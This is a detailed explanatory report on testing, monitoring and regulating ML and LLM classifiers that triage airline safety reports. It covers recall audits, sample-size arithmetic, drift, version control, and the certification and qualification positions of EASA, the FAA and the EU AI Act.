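A hypothetical airline receives 20,000 reports a year and sorts them with a classifier. A mechanic finds water in a fuel sample and writes that the tank "took ages to drain clear". The classifier misses the fuel contamination, so the report waits six days among the routine ones. During that time, other aircraft refuel from the same truck because nobody has considered taking it out of service. The fuel supplier's tests or another mechanic's sample may still reveal the water. Someone who skims all new reports each day may also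 notice the problem, if they know what slow draining can mean.

A routing error can be harder to notice. Suppose the classifier labels the tired captain's report "runway incursion" but not "fatigue". The report goes to the airport team, so the people who plan crew rosters don't see it when they decide whether to keep four-leg evening duties. The airport team would probably send back an irrelevant report, but this one does concern them, so they have no reason to. The error may then go unnoticed unless the captain asks why nobody looked at the roster.

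A software update can create a false trend. For example, an airline shortens evening duties in March, and in April the supplier updates the model behind the classifier. Reports labelled "fatigue" fall from 40 a month to 28, so managers extend the new roster to the whole fleet. If an analyst runs April's reports through the old version and it labels 39 of them "fatigue", the update caused nearly all of the fall. A survey of crews might also show that fatigue had not fallen, but probably months later.

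A classifier can file reports of a new hazard under an existing category. Suppose crews begin to see false positions on their navigation displays because someone on the ground is transmitting fake satellite signals. The taxonomy has no category for this, so the classifier files the reports under "navigation equipment failure". The airline replaces working receivers and does not warn its crews. Its workshop may eventually question the diagnosis after finding nothing wrong with the receivers. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA uses the term "novelty" for data like these, which seem to fall within a tool's intended conditions only because the description of those conditions is incomplete.

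The barriers help determine how accurate the tool has to be. Suppose 200 of the airline's reports each year concern fuel contamination, and the safety manager will accept at most five that nobody reads promptly. The number that slip through is:

unread cases = cases × (1 − recall) × (1 − share of misses the barrier catches)

If the daily skim catches three quarters of the reports the classifier misses, a recall of 90% is enough, because 200 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 5. Without the skim, recall would have to be 97.5%. The airline would also need evidence for the "three quarters", since a vaguely worded report may get past both the classifier and the person skimming. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) gives the general principle that assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the tool.

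### A short assurance argument

An assurance argument links each claim about a tool to the evidence for it. For the fuel contamination classifier, it could fit in one table:

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use and limits | The tool picks out English narratives by the airline's own staff for same-day reading. It does not close reports or supply figures for trend charts. | A written procedure, and a check of what staff actually do with the output |
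| Representative data | The test reports resemble those now arriving. | A comparison by aircraft type, reporter's job, length and form |
| Performance | The tool finds at least 90% of fuel contamination reports. | Results for this category, with confidence limits, on reports that played no part in development |
| Wording | Abbreviations, misspellings and unusual phrasing rarely change the result. | Tests on rewritten reports |
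| Monitoring | The office would notice a serious decline within three months. | Regular samples that staff label without seeing the tool's answer |
| Fallback | The office can manage without the tool. | A practice day on which staff read every new report |

The limits in the first row matter because people find new uses for a tool once they have it. A classifier that the airline tested only for same-day reading could end up supplying data for the monthly safety chart, where its false alarms would do more damage. EASA suggests that authorities ask what a system should and should not be used for.

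The fallback is practical here because the airline receives about 80 reports per working day, and reading each for one minute would take about 80 minutes. An authority with ten times as many reports would need a different plan, such as a keyword search for the most urgent categories.

The safety manager should set the targets before seeing any results. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives this advice to lawyers, who use similar software to find the documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. The paper's validation plan also names who will check the sample and what result would require a correction. The paper says one page may be enough for a simple case.

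### Representative data and unusual wording

EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) describes the agency's main research on how to test machine learning for aviation. Over two years, the aerospace consultancy Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory and the software company Numalis tried out methods on three systems: one that transcribed air traffic controllers' speech, one that detected damage in pictures of aircraft, and one that helped drones avoid collisions. None classified safety reports, so the findings apply to report analysis only by analogy.

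EASA defines a dataset as representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in the tool's actual input. The MLEAP researchers identified more than 15 factors that affect representativeness and completeness, but found no method that could measure the effect of even a few of them separately. Every method needed expert interpretation. An airline can compare its test reports with new ones only on characteristics that someone has thought to record, such as aircraft type or report length.

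Mascia and colleagues point out that ASRS reports over-represent events that somebody noticed and survived. A tool with 90% recall on these reports finds 90% of the reports about contamination, but those may cover a much smaller share of the cases of contaminated fuel.

The MLEAP researchers also found that a dataset cannot both be fully representative and cover rare cases well. A representative test set of 1,000 reports would contain only ten about fuel contamination. With 100 such reports among the 1,000, the airline could measure recall much more reliably, but the measured precision would be far too high, as in the earlier example of trucks on a runway. The airline could use this enriched set to measure recall and an ordinary month's reports to measure precision.

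Mathematics is of only limited help in predicting how a model will perform on new reports. Researchers have derived generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, provided that both come from the same distribution. In the MLEAP experiments, the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, so an airline that uses BERT or an LLM has to rely mostly on tests. The MLEAP researchers also recommend looking at how the errors are distributed. A classifier that is right 95% of the time might make its errors at random, or it might misclassify most of the reports by mechanics.

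To test robustness to wording, an analyst can rewrite known reports in ways that should not change the classifier's answer. "Water in the fuel sample" might become "H2O in fuel smpl" or "sample cloudy, drained twice". If the analyst rewrites 50 reports six times each, and the classifier's answer changes for 30 of the 300 versions, its failure rate is 10%. The analyst should then look for a pattern in those 30. LLMs can produce such versions quickly, but they may share the classifier's weaknesses, as in the FAA's test on synthetic reports.

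The test should also include small changes to the input that ought to change the output. EASA defines a stable model as one whose output changes little when its input changes little. This definition suits sensor readings better than text, because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "No water in the fuel sample" differs from the original by one word, and a good classifier should give the opposite answer.

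### Twenty misses among 19,640 reports

Rare categories are the hardest to test. Suppose the classifier's true recall for fuel contamination is 0.90 and its precision is 0.50. It flags 360 reports, 180 of them correctly, and misses 20. Staff already read the flagged reports, so they soon learn the precision. To learn the recall, they also have to look for the 20 misses among the 19,640 unflagged reports, or about one in every 980 reports.

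If an auditor reads n unflagged reports chosen at random, the chance of seeing no miss at all is about:

(1 − 20/19,640)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no misses falls to 5% when the auditor reads about 2,900 reports. The exact number is slightly lower, at about 2,730, because the auditor would not draw the same report twice. Even at one minute per report, an audit with a 95% chance of finding at least one miss would take around 46 hours.

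A smaller audit can be falsely reassuring. An auditor who checked only 300 reports would have a 74% chance of finding no misses. If a random sample of n reports contains no misses, the office can be 95% confident that the share of misses in the whole pile is at most about 3/n, which Ahmadia and colleagues call the "Rule of Three". For 300 reports, that limit is 1%, or 196 misses. Since the classifier found 180 cases, its recall could be as low as 48%.

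Recall cannot be found by subtracting from 100% the share of misses among the unflagged reports, which lawyers call elusion. In the airline's case, elusion is 0.1%, but recall is 90%. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. Reviewers sample 1,500 of the 491,500 documents that the software rejected and find ten relevant ones. Elusion is therefore 0.67%, but the estimated recall is 67%, and the true figure could plausibly be between 41% and 83%.

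The airline's larger audit would leave similar uncertainty. A sample of 2,730 reports would contain about three misses on average. Finding three would suggest about 22 in the whole pile, but would be consistent with anything from about four to 63, so recall could be between 74% and 98%.

Auditing only the unflagged reports can also make recall look too high, according to *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. If the airline assumed that all 360 flagged reports were correctly flagged, it would calculate a recall of 360/380, or 95%. It also needs to check a sample of the flagged reports.

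An office can calculate how large an audit should be from its target. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* bases the calculation on the number of relevant documents found, the number left unreviewed, the minimum recall and the expected elusion. With 180 cases found and a target of 0.90, the airline can miss at most 180 × (1/0.90 − 1) = 20 cases. If an audit of 2,730 reports finds none, the airline can be 95% confident that it has missed fewer than 20, and so that it has met the target. But a classifier that only just met the target would nearly always fail this test.

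The audit also depends on the auditor's judgement. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that, after labelling the sample blind, reviewers recheck their disagreements with the software and log every label they change. This second look could matter in the airline's audit, because one wrongly labelled report among three would change the estimated number of misses by a third.

### Testing with 59 known cases

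Another approach is to take reports known to concern fuel contamination and count how many the classifier finds. A classifier with a true recall of 0.95 would find all of r randomly chosen cases with a probability of 0.95ʳ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. So if the classifier finds all 59, the airline can claim a recall above 0.95 with 95% confidence.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, give a general formula that also allows for some misses. They use it to decide when lawyers can stop searching, but the same arithmetic works for testing a classifier:

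| Known cases | Misses allowed | Recall that the result supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 74% |
| 14 | 0 | 80% |
| 22 | 1 | 80% |
| 29 | 0 | 90% |
| 46 | 1 | 90% |
| 59 | 0 | 95% |
| 93 | 1 | 95% |

The barriers therefore affect how much testing the airline has to do. With the daily skim, it needs to show 90% recall, which takes at least 29 known cases. Without the skim, it needs to show 97.5%, which takes at least 119 cases.

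A good classifier can easily fail a test that allows no misses. One with a true recall of 98% would find all 59 cases only 30% of the time. Allowing a few misses in a larger set makes the test fairer and the result less sensitive to labelling errors. Lewis and colleagues warn that when a rule requires every known case, a single coding error can have large consequences. For example, if one of the 59 reports is actually about hydraulic fluid and was included by mistake, a classifier that correctly excludes it would fail the test.

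The 59 cases have to be a random sample of all fuel contamination reports, which is hard to obtain. At one case per 100 reports, the airline would have to read about 5,900 randomly chosen reports to find them. It could instead draw 59 from the reports that analysts coded as fuel contamination before the classifier was introduced. But that set would leave out any report that analysts overlooked because of its wording, so the result would apply only to contamination that analysts can recognise.

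The cases must also be new to the classifier. Public ASRS reports are a doubtful choice for testing an LLM, because its general training data may have included them. Recent reports from the airline's own files would be safer.

Repeating a test until the tool passes defeats the purpose of the test. Lewis and colleagues describe lawyers who sample the unreviewed documents, go back to work if they find a relevant one, and stop the first time they find none. This process tends to stop when a sample happens to miss the relevant documents that remain. Suppose the airline's classifier has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the supplier submits five versions that are no better than the first. If each version is tested on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. The airline should record every attempt, including the failures.

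### Cheaper ways to find the misses

A stratified sample divides the unflagged reports into groups and takes a larger share from those where misses are more likely. The classifier's scores can define the groups. Suppose 1,640 of the unflagged reports scored just below the threshold and contain 16 of the 20 misses. An auditor would need to read only about 280 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 2,730 when sampling from all the unflagged reports.

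This saving has a drawback, because the other four misses are among 18,000 reports that the classifier scored very low, and these misses may be the oddly worded reports that matter most. If an auditor read 900 of the 18,000 and found no misses, the group could still contain as many as 60. An office that skipped this group would be relying on the classifier's scores to test the classifier. The office could also group reports in ways that do not depend on the scores, such as by language, reporter's job or type of form.

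A second, different search can both estimate the number of misses and recover some of them. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. Suppose a keyword search finds 120 genuine fuel contamination reports, and the classifier had already found 108 of them. If the two searches are independent, the classifier's recall is about 108/120, or 90%, and the total number of cases is:

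180 × 120 / 108 = 200

The keyword search has also found 12 of the 20 reports the classifier missed, whereas the audit of 2,730 reports would find about three. Staff would have to read the search's false alarms too, but perhaps only a few hundred.

Two searches of the same text are rarely independent. Both will find a report containing "fuel contaminated with water" but may miss one containing "took ages to drain clear". If the classifier had already found 117 of the 120 reports, its recall would appear to be 97.5% when it was really 90%. A search that starts from other data would be a better check. For example, the airline could list every aircraft that had a fuel filter replaced early and read the reports about those aircraft from the week of the replacement.

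Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, combine several models instead of two searches. The estimate depends on how many relevant documents only one model found (f₁) and how many exactly two found (f₂). A common version of Chao's formula estimates the number that no model found as:

f₁² / (2f₂)

If only one model found 24 of the reports and exactly two models found another 36, the formula suggests that all the models missed about eight more. The method performed well on several datasets in simulations of research-paper screening. But the estimate would be too low if the models tend to miss the same kinds of reports, so an airline should test the method on its own reports before relying on it.

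### When an accurate tool becomes less accurate

Drift is a change in reports, operations or categories that makes a once accurate tool less accurate. EASA's guidance warns that data from a different time than the training data are likely to follow a different distribution. In safety reporting, there are several ordinary causes:

- **New aircraft** bring names of systems and warning messages that the classifier has never seen.
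- **New procedures** change what counts as an error. An altitude that was correct last year may now be a deviation.
- **New report forms** change what people write. If the form fills in the aircraft type automatically, reporters may stop mentioning it in the narrative.
- **New taxonomies** change the right answer. A classifier trained before ASRS added its fatigue code could never assign it.

Precision can also fall when a hazard becomes less common, even if the classifier has not changed. Suppose the fuel supplier fixes its trucks and the airline's contamination reports drop from 200 a year to 50. The classifier still finds 90% of them and wrongly flags about 0.9% of the others. It now flags about 226 reports, only 45 of them correctly, so its precision has fallen from 50% to 20%. Staff who see four false alarms for every real case may start to ignore the flags.

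Before introducing a tool, developers can check for drift by testing it on later reports than those used to train it. For example, they might train it on reports up to 2023 and test it separately on reports from 2024, 2025 and 2026. If they split all the reports at random instead, the training set would include reports about the same new aircraft and procedures as the test set, and the tool would seem better prepared for change than it is.

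For rare categories, even a test by year may not show whether the classifier has become less accurate. If it finds 46 of 50 cases in one year and 41 of 50 in the next, the difference could easily be chance. The office can also track signals that are available sooner, such as the number of reports flagged each week, the share of unfamiliar words and how often analysts change a label. None of these measures accuracy, but a sudden jump is a good reason to read a sample of reports.

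### Freezing and updating the tool

A frozen model does not change while it is in use. EASA distinguishes this from online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting itself to the data it receives. Changes in the reports can still cause drift, but freezing keeps the software from also changing without anyone's knowledge. The office also has to freeze the prompt, thresholds, abbreviation list and taxonomy, since changing any of them can alter the labels. It should store each label with a record of the versions that produced it.

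An office that uses a commercial LLM may be unable to freeze it or to follow the FAA's recommendation to host its own model. It could instead run the same few hundred reports through the tool every week and compare the answers, which would at least reveal an unannounced update.

Before switching to a new version, the office should run a regression test, in which both versions process the same reports. It should compare the results for individual reports as well as the totals. Suppose the old version finds 180 of 200 known fuel contamination reports and the new one finds 183. The new version may have found 12 reports that the old one missed, but lost nine others. If all nine came from mechanics at one base, the update has made the tool worse for that base, and the airline should keep the old version until the supplier fixes the problem.

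The regression set becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. Once developers have adjusted several versions of the tool to pass it, a high score partly reflects their familiarity with the set. The office can withhold some reports from the developers and replace part of the set each year, which also adds new aircraft and new wording.

Trend charts need a separate check when the tool is updated. If the old version labels 40 of June's reports "fatigue" and the new one labels 52 of the same reports, the update alone has raised the count by 30%. The office can run the new version on earlier years and redraw the chart, or mark the date of the change and avoid comparing figures from before and after it.

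The tool also needs new tests when people change how they use it, even if the software stays the same. EASA's MLEAP researchers propose a development process in which developers revisit the tool's intended use and repeat the earlier checks if the requirements of the wider system change. If the airline stopped its daily skim to save time, the classifier would need a recall of 97.5% instead of 90%, and 29 known cases would no longer be enough evidence.

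## Does a report-analysis tool need certification or approval?

As of December 2026, airlines in the EU, the UK and the United States can use software to classify their safety reports without having it certified or approved. They must manage the risks it brings, and their aviation authority can inspect how they do so. EASA thinks organisations should formally qualify some of these tools, depending on how much people rely on unchecked output.

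### Certification, tool qualification and oversight

Certification applies to aircraft and the equipment installed in them. For example, an authority checks that the design of a cockpit display meets the safety requirements. A report classifier runs on an office computer, so it does not need certification, even if every report it processes concerns a certified aircraft.

Tool qualification applies to software that helps people build or check something else. For example, an aircraft manufacturer might use one program to look for errors in another that will run on the aircraft. If nobody repeats that check by other means, the manufacturer must show that the checking program is reliable enough. Qualification covers a particular use, so a tool qualified for one project does not automatically qualify for the next.

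Oversight applies to the organisation. Inspectors audit how an airline finds hazards and controls risks, and they can ask about a classifier that helps with either.

| | EU | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of aircraft equipment | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Tool qualification | Not required, but EASA favours it for some tools | Not required | Not required |
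| Oversight of the management system | Applies, under ORO.GEN.200 for air operators | Applies, under the retained ORO.GEN.200 | Applies, under Part 5 |

### What an airline already has to do

In the EU, ORO.GEN.130, a companion to the management-system rule, lists the changes that need the authority's prior approval. They include changes to an air operator's lines of responsibility and to its safety policy, but not a new method of identifying hazards. An airline could therefore introduce a classifier without approval, as long as the same people remained accountable for the reports. Under EASA's guidance on the rule, larger operators should still have a documented process for assessing changes that could harm safety. If the airline buys the tool, ORO.GEN.205 requires it to consider the hazards that come with the purchase.

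The occurrence-reporting regulation requires organisations to check the quality of their data, in particular whether the stored record is consistent with the original report. Those checks should cover any codes that software writes into the database.

The UK kept these rules when it left the EU system, so a British airline is in much the same position. The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. Instead, its government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, in their own fields. The CAA set out its approach to AI in 2024 but did not create an approval scheme for office tools like these.

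In the United States, section 5.51 of Part 5 requires a company to apply safety risk management when it introduces a new system or revises an existing one. For a classifier that picks out urgent reports, the work might go as follows:

1. The airline describes the tool's purpose, the people and procedures around it, and its links to other systems.
2. It identifies hazards, such as an urgent report that waits six days because the classifier missed it.
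3. It assesses how likely and how serious the result could be.
4. It designs a control, such as a daily skim of all new reports, and judges whether the risk would be acceptable with that control in place.

Part 5 does not set a minimum accuracy. An airline might argue that a classifier is an office aid, not a "system" as the rule uses the word. That argument is reasonable for a search tool that analysts use occasionally, but weak for a tool that determines which reports people read, because such a tool changes how the airline finds hazards.

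As a further safeguard, a committee reviews voluntary reports made under the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Programs. The committee includes the company, the FAA and usually the employees' union. To replace part of this review with software, an airline would have to change its agreement with the FAA.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan and not a rule. It separates making AI safe from using AI to improve safety, and report analysis belongs mainly to the second. Like EASA, it distinguishes frozen models ("learned" AI) from those that keep changing in use ("learning" AI), and it favours starting with lower-risk uses. A frozen classifier that suggests codes fits this approach well, but the roadmap gives airlines no procedure for qualifying one.

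US agencies have separate instructions for the AI they use. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The tool that flagged the collision-avoidance alerts at San Francisco could count as high-impact if its output was a main reason for the ban on parallel landings.

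### Do the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply?

The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. An ordinary report classifier is very unlikely to count as high-risk, although parts of the definition seem to describe it.

The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains the test in Article 6(1). An AI system is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

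- It is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product.
- The product has to undergo a conformity assessment by a third party.

A "safety component" is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or is one whose failure would endanger people or property. The Commission's examples of safety functions include "monitoring and detection of situations which may lead to physical harm". A classifier that looks for reports of fuel contamination seems to perform this function, and if it misses a report, an aircraft may take off with water in its tanks.

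But the component has to belong to a product. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system in a train that monitors speed limits to prevent collisions. The equivalent in aviation would be software in an aircraft, whereas a report classifier is used in an airline's safety office, which is not a product. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, the annex's entry for the EU's main aviation safety law also covers only the design, production and marketing of unmanned aircraft and their equipment. A report classifier also fails the second condition, because no third party has to assess it.

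The airline's classifier falls outside the Act's high-risk category because it is not part of a regulated product. Calling it a productivity tool would not be enough. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the software would still be a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. The guidelines were still a consultation draft in May 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a similar distinction to the Act. Under it, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

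Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in aviation products. Article 108 instead requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. The July 2026 amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law, including those on air operations, the field that covers airlines' management systems (see *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). But the duty still concerns safety components, so it does not give the Commission a reason to regulate an ordinary report classifier.

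A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The National Law Review notes that the list includes employment and critical infrastructure. The infrastructure entry names road traffic, utilities and digital infrastructure but not aviation. The employment entry could matter because it covers AI intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance. An airline that used report analysis to rate individual pilots could bring the tool under the high-risk rules, and would probably also discourage pilots from reporting.

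The amendment postponed the main deadlines:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The duty to promote AI literacy, which the 2026 amendment later softened |
| 27 July 2026 | The duty to take the Act's requirements into account in aviation rules |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for products covered by Annex I |

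The AI literacy duty applies to an airline that uses a report classifier, because it covers everyone who uses an AI system professionally. The airline must take measures to help its staff understand the tool, but it does not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. An afternoon of training on what recall means and which reports the classifier tends to miss would be a sensible start.

### EASA's four levels

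EASA classifies AI in aviation by the relationship between the software and its user. The table gives the levels as EASA described them in September 2026. The examples from report analysis are an interpretation.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | An overnight count of reports by language, kept for the IT department |
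| 1 | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions | Suggested codes, similar reports or a proposed risk class |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Merging duplicates, with staff able to undo each merge |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Closing reports that nobody has read |

The line between Levels 0 and 1 is unclear for trend charts. Suppose a classifier codes the day's reports overnight and updates a chart of runway incursions. Nobody interacts with the classifier, which suggests Level 0, but managers use the chart to decide whether to replace signs, which suggests Level 1.

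Hardly anything in a safety office is Level 0 on a strict reading, because the office analyses reports to decide what to do, but a loose reading would let a supplier put any tool that only produces information at that level. The difference matters because EASA's current guidance on machine learning, Issue 02 of its AI concept paper, sets objectives only for Levels 1 and 2. A chart can also move up a level because managers start using it, even if the software hasn't changed.

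The levels describe how much the software does by itself, not how much harm it could do. Ranking an urgent report last at Level 1 may do more harm than a wrong merge at Level 2 that an analyst undoes the next morning. EASA's guidance therefore also adjusts its objectives to the risk.

The examples in Issue 02 include three uses in safety management: checking the quality of the European Central Repository, extracting data from safety reports and classifying the reports' risk. EASA therefore regards report analysis as within the scope of its AI guidance. But the three uses together take up less than a page, while an example on predicting how fast aircraft climb and descend takes up about 26. EASA also states that Issue 02 is not yet definitive guidance.

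### Where EASA's new rules stand

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the AI Act's high-risk requirements. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists the main subjects as AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and reports a three-month consultation. The specifications are generic because EASA wanted them to support the aviation fields named in Article 108 of the Act first and possibly others later.

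A second proposal was due in 2026 to add the generic specifications to the rules for each field, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It would matter more to airlines because it could specify which organisations have to do what. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent AI work did not include the proposal, so it had probably not been published by then.

The plan for the project, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulations that EASA intends to amend. The list includes the air operations regulation, which contains ORO.GEN.200, so new AI provisions could eventually affect an airline's management system. It does not include the occurrence-reporting regulation, which only the European Parliament and the Council can amend, so EASA plans no changes to the reporting duties under this project.

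In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds Level 3 and more techniques, including reinforcement learning (software that learns from rewards) and symbolic AI (software that works with explicit rules and knowledge). EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and called it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. In December EASA's website still listed it as a proposal.

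Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of work for 2024–2027, alongside the rulemaking and the concept paper. An airline that wants to know how EASA will treat its classifier should probably follow this strand most closely.

### When EASA thinks a tool should be qualified

EASA explained its position most clearly in the September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The near-term uses of AI it listed include some that closely match report analysis: tools that find patterns in large datasets, "prioritise safety information" or help identify emerging risks.

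EASA wants a risk-based filter, suited to each field of aviation, for tools that approved organisations use. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is a policy position that airlines do not have to follow yet.

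Much depends on what "fully" and "independently" mean. A full check has to cover every output, including labels the software did not assign. An analyst who confirms "bird strike" without looking for other events has checked only part of the output.

"Independently" is harder to interpret. In the rules for flight software, a check is independent if someone other than the author does it. By that standard, an analyst's review of a classifier's suggestions is independent, because the analyst did not produce them. But automation bias can lead the analyst to accept a wrong suggestion, so a psychologist would probably call the check independent only if the analyst coded the report before seeing the classifier's suggestion.

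The first meaning would exempt almost any tool with an "accept" button, but almost no useful tool would qualify under the second, because a tool saves no time if analysts must still code every report unaided. EASA's paper does not settle the question. A workable compromise would let analysts see the suggestions but require the organisation to measure how many of the tool's mistakes the analysts catch, using planted errors or blind recoding.

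EASA's view of human oversight supports such a measurement. The agency writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks for a clear and workable role with training, responsibility and the ability to override the software. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic. An analyst who has to confirm 400 suggestions in an eight-hour shift has just over a minute for each, which is hardly realistic for reports that take six minutes to code.

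### The same logic in flight software

EASA's position resembles a long-standing rule in DO-178C, the main standard for developing software in aircraft. Under that rule, developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard specifies. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify tools.

The required effort depends on what a mistake by the tool could do:

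- **Criterion 1** covers tools that could put an error into the flight software, such as a program that writes code.
- **Criterion 2** covers tools that could fail to detect an error, when developers also use their results to justify cutting back other steps.
- **Criterion 3** covers tools that could fail to detect an error but replace only the check they automate.

It also depends on how serious a failure of the flight software would be. DO-178C combines the two factors into a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

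| Worst effect of a failure in flight | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the user mainly has to show that the tool meets written requirements for its intended use. TQL-4 also requires evidence of how the developer specified and tested the tool. An airline could produce the TQL-5 evidence with its own reports. It would need the supplier's help with the additional evidence for TQL-4, and the supplier of a commercial LLM may not provide that help.

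These standards don't apply to a report classifier, and the comparison has limits. Requirements can specify exactly which errors a code-checking tool should detect, but usually only how often a classifier should be right, such as finding 90% of fuel contamination reports. The severity scale also doesn't apply directly, because a missed report leads to an accident only if several other barriers fail too.

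### A ranked queue whose lower end nobody reads

The earlier hypothetical airline receives 20,000 reports a year. Suppose its software now ranks them by urgency, and the staff read the top 60%, or 12,000, and never open the other 8,000.

Experts who read every report marked as urgent verify only part of the ranking, because nobody checks the reports that the software ranks low. Suppose that 100 reports a year require prompt action and the software places 95 of them among the 12,000 that analysts read. The analysts can study all 12,000 carefully without finding any sign of the other five.

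An audit is not full verification either. If an analyst reads a random 5% of the unread reports, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that the sample includes none of the five. The airline would still be relying on a ranking it had not fully verified, so under EASA's position it should qualify the tool.

By analogy with DO-178C, the ranking would fall under Criterion 3 if it replaced only the first reading of the low-ranked reports. If the airline also cancelled its daily skim because the ranking seemed so good, the same software would fall under Criterion 2, since the airline would have removed another chance to catch the software's mistakes.

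The airline could avoid the problem by reading the lower end later, but it has to do so soon enough for the check to be useful. A check two weeks later would formally count as full verification, but it would be too late for aircraft that had refuelled from a contaminated truck in the meantime.

An EU airline that leaves reports unread may also be breaking the law. It must analyse the occurrences it collects, though the regulation does not specify whether software may do the whole analysis of some of them. If the tool ranks a mandatory report too low, the airline may miss the 72-hour deadline for passing it to the authority, even if the tool is qualified.

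### The unfinished standard for machine learning

DO-178C predates the use of machine learning in aircraft. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, are preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to cover that use.

The draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025. The draft's title, as given in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), describes a process for developing and certifying "aeronautical products implementing AI". EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the standard as still under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026, and a June 2026 workshop presentation, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), also puts publication at the end of the year.

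Publishing the standard would not create a duty for safety offices, because the standard covers products, not office tools. An airline could still borrow its methods, for example for managing training data. ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, also lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix may be closer to what an airline needs, although ISO 22440 is not specific to aviation.

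### Light treatment or formal qualification?

One argument for light requirements is that analysing reports without a tool is often worse than using one. The number of reports is growing faster than the number of staff, so some reports may get only a hurried reading while a tool is being qualified. Human coders also make many mistakes, and they are not required to meet a measured level of recall.

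Qualification could also discourage airlines from updating a tool to correct for drift. If an airline had to repeat the full process for every new version, it might keep using an old one that no longer analyses new reports accurately.

For a small office, qualifying a tool may take longer than doing the work by hand. In the previous section's example, one audit for missed fuel contamination reports took about 46 hours. The airline with the ranked queue could skim all 8,000 of its unread reports in about 133 hours, at one minute each. If its supplier updated the tool three times a year and every update needed such an audit, the audits would take about 138 hours, slightly longer than skimming the reports.

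The calculation changes for larger organisations and shared tools. An authority with ten times as many reports would need about 1,330 hours to skim the lower end of them, but the audit would take about as long as before if misses were equally common. If 30 airlines used the same classifier, the supplier could prepare much of the evidence once, and each airline would only have to check that the tool worked on its own reports.

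The main argument for formal qualification is that the people who could correct the tool's worst mistakes do not see them. An airline's own review under its management system may not reveal relevant reports that the tool missed, because the staff who assess it mostly see the reports it found. A supplier has a commercial interest in a favourable test, and few inspectors have the training to question one. Under a formal process, requirements would at least have to be written in advance, failed tests recorded and new versions controlled.

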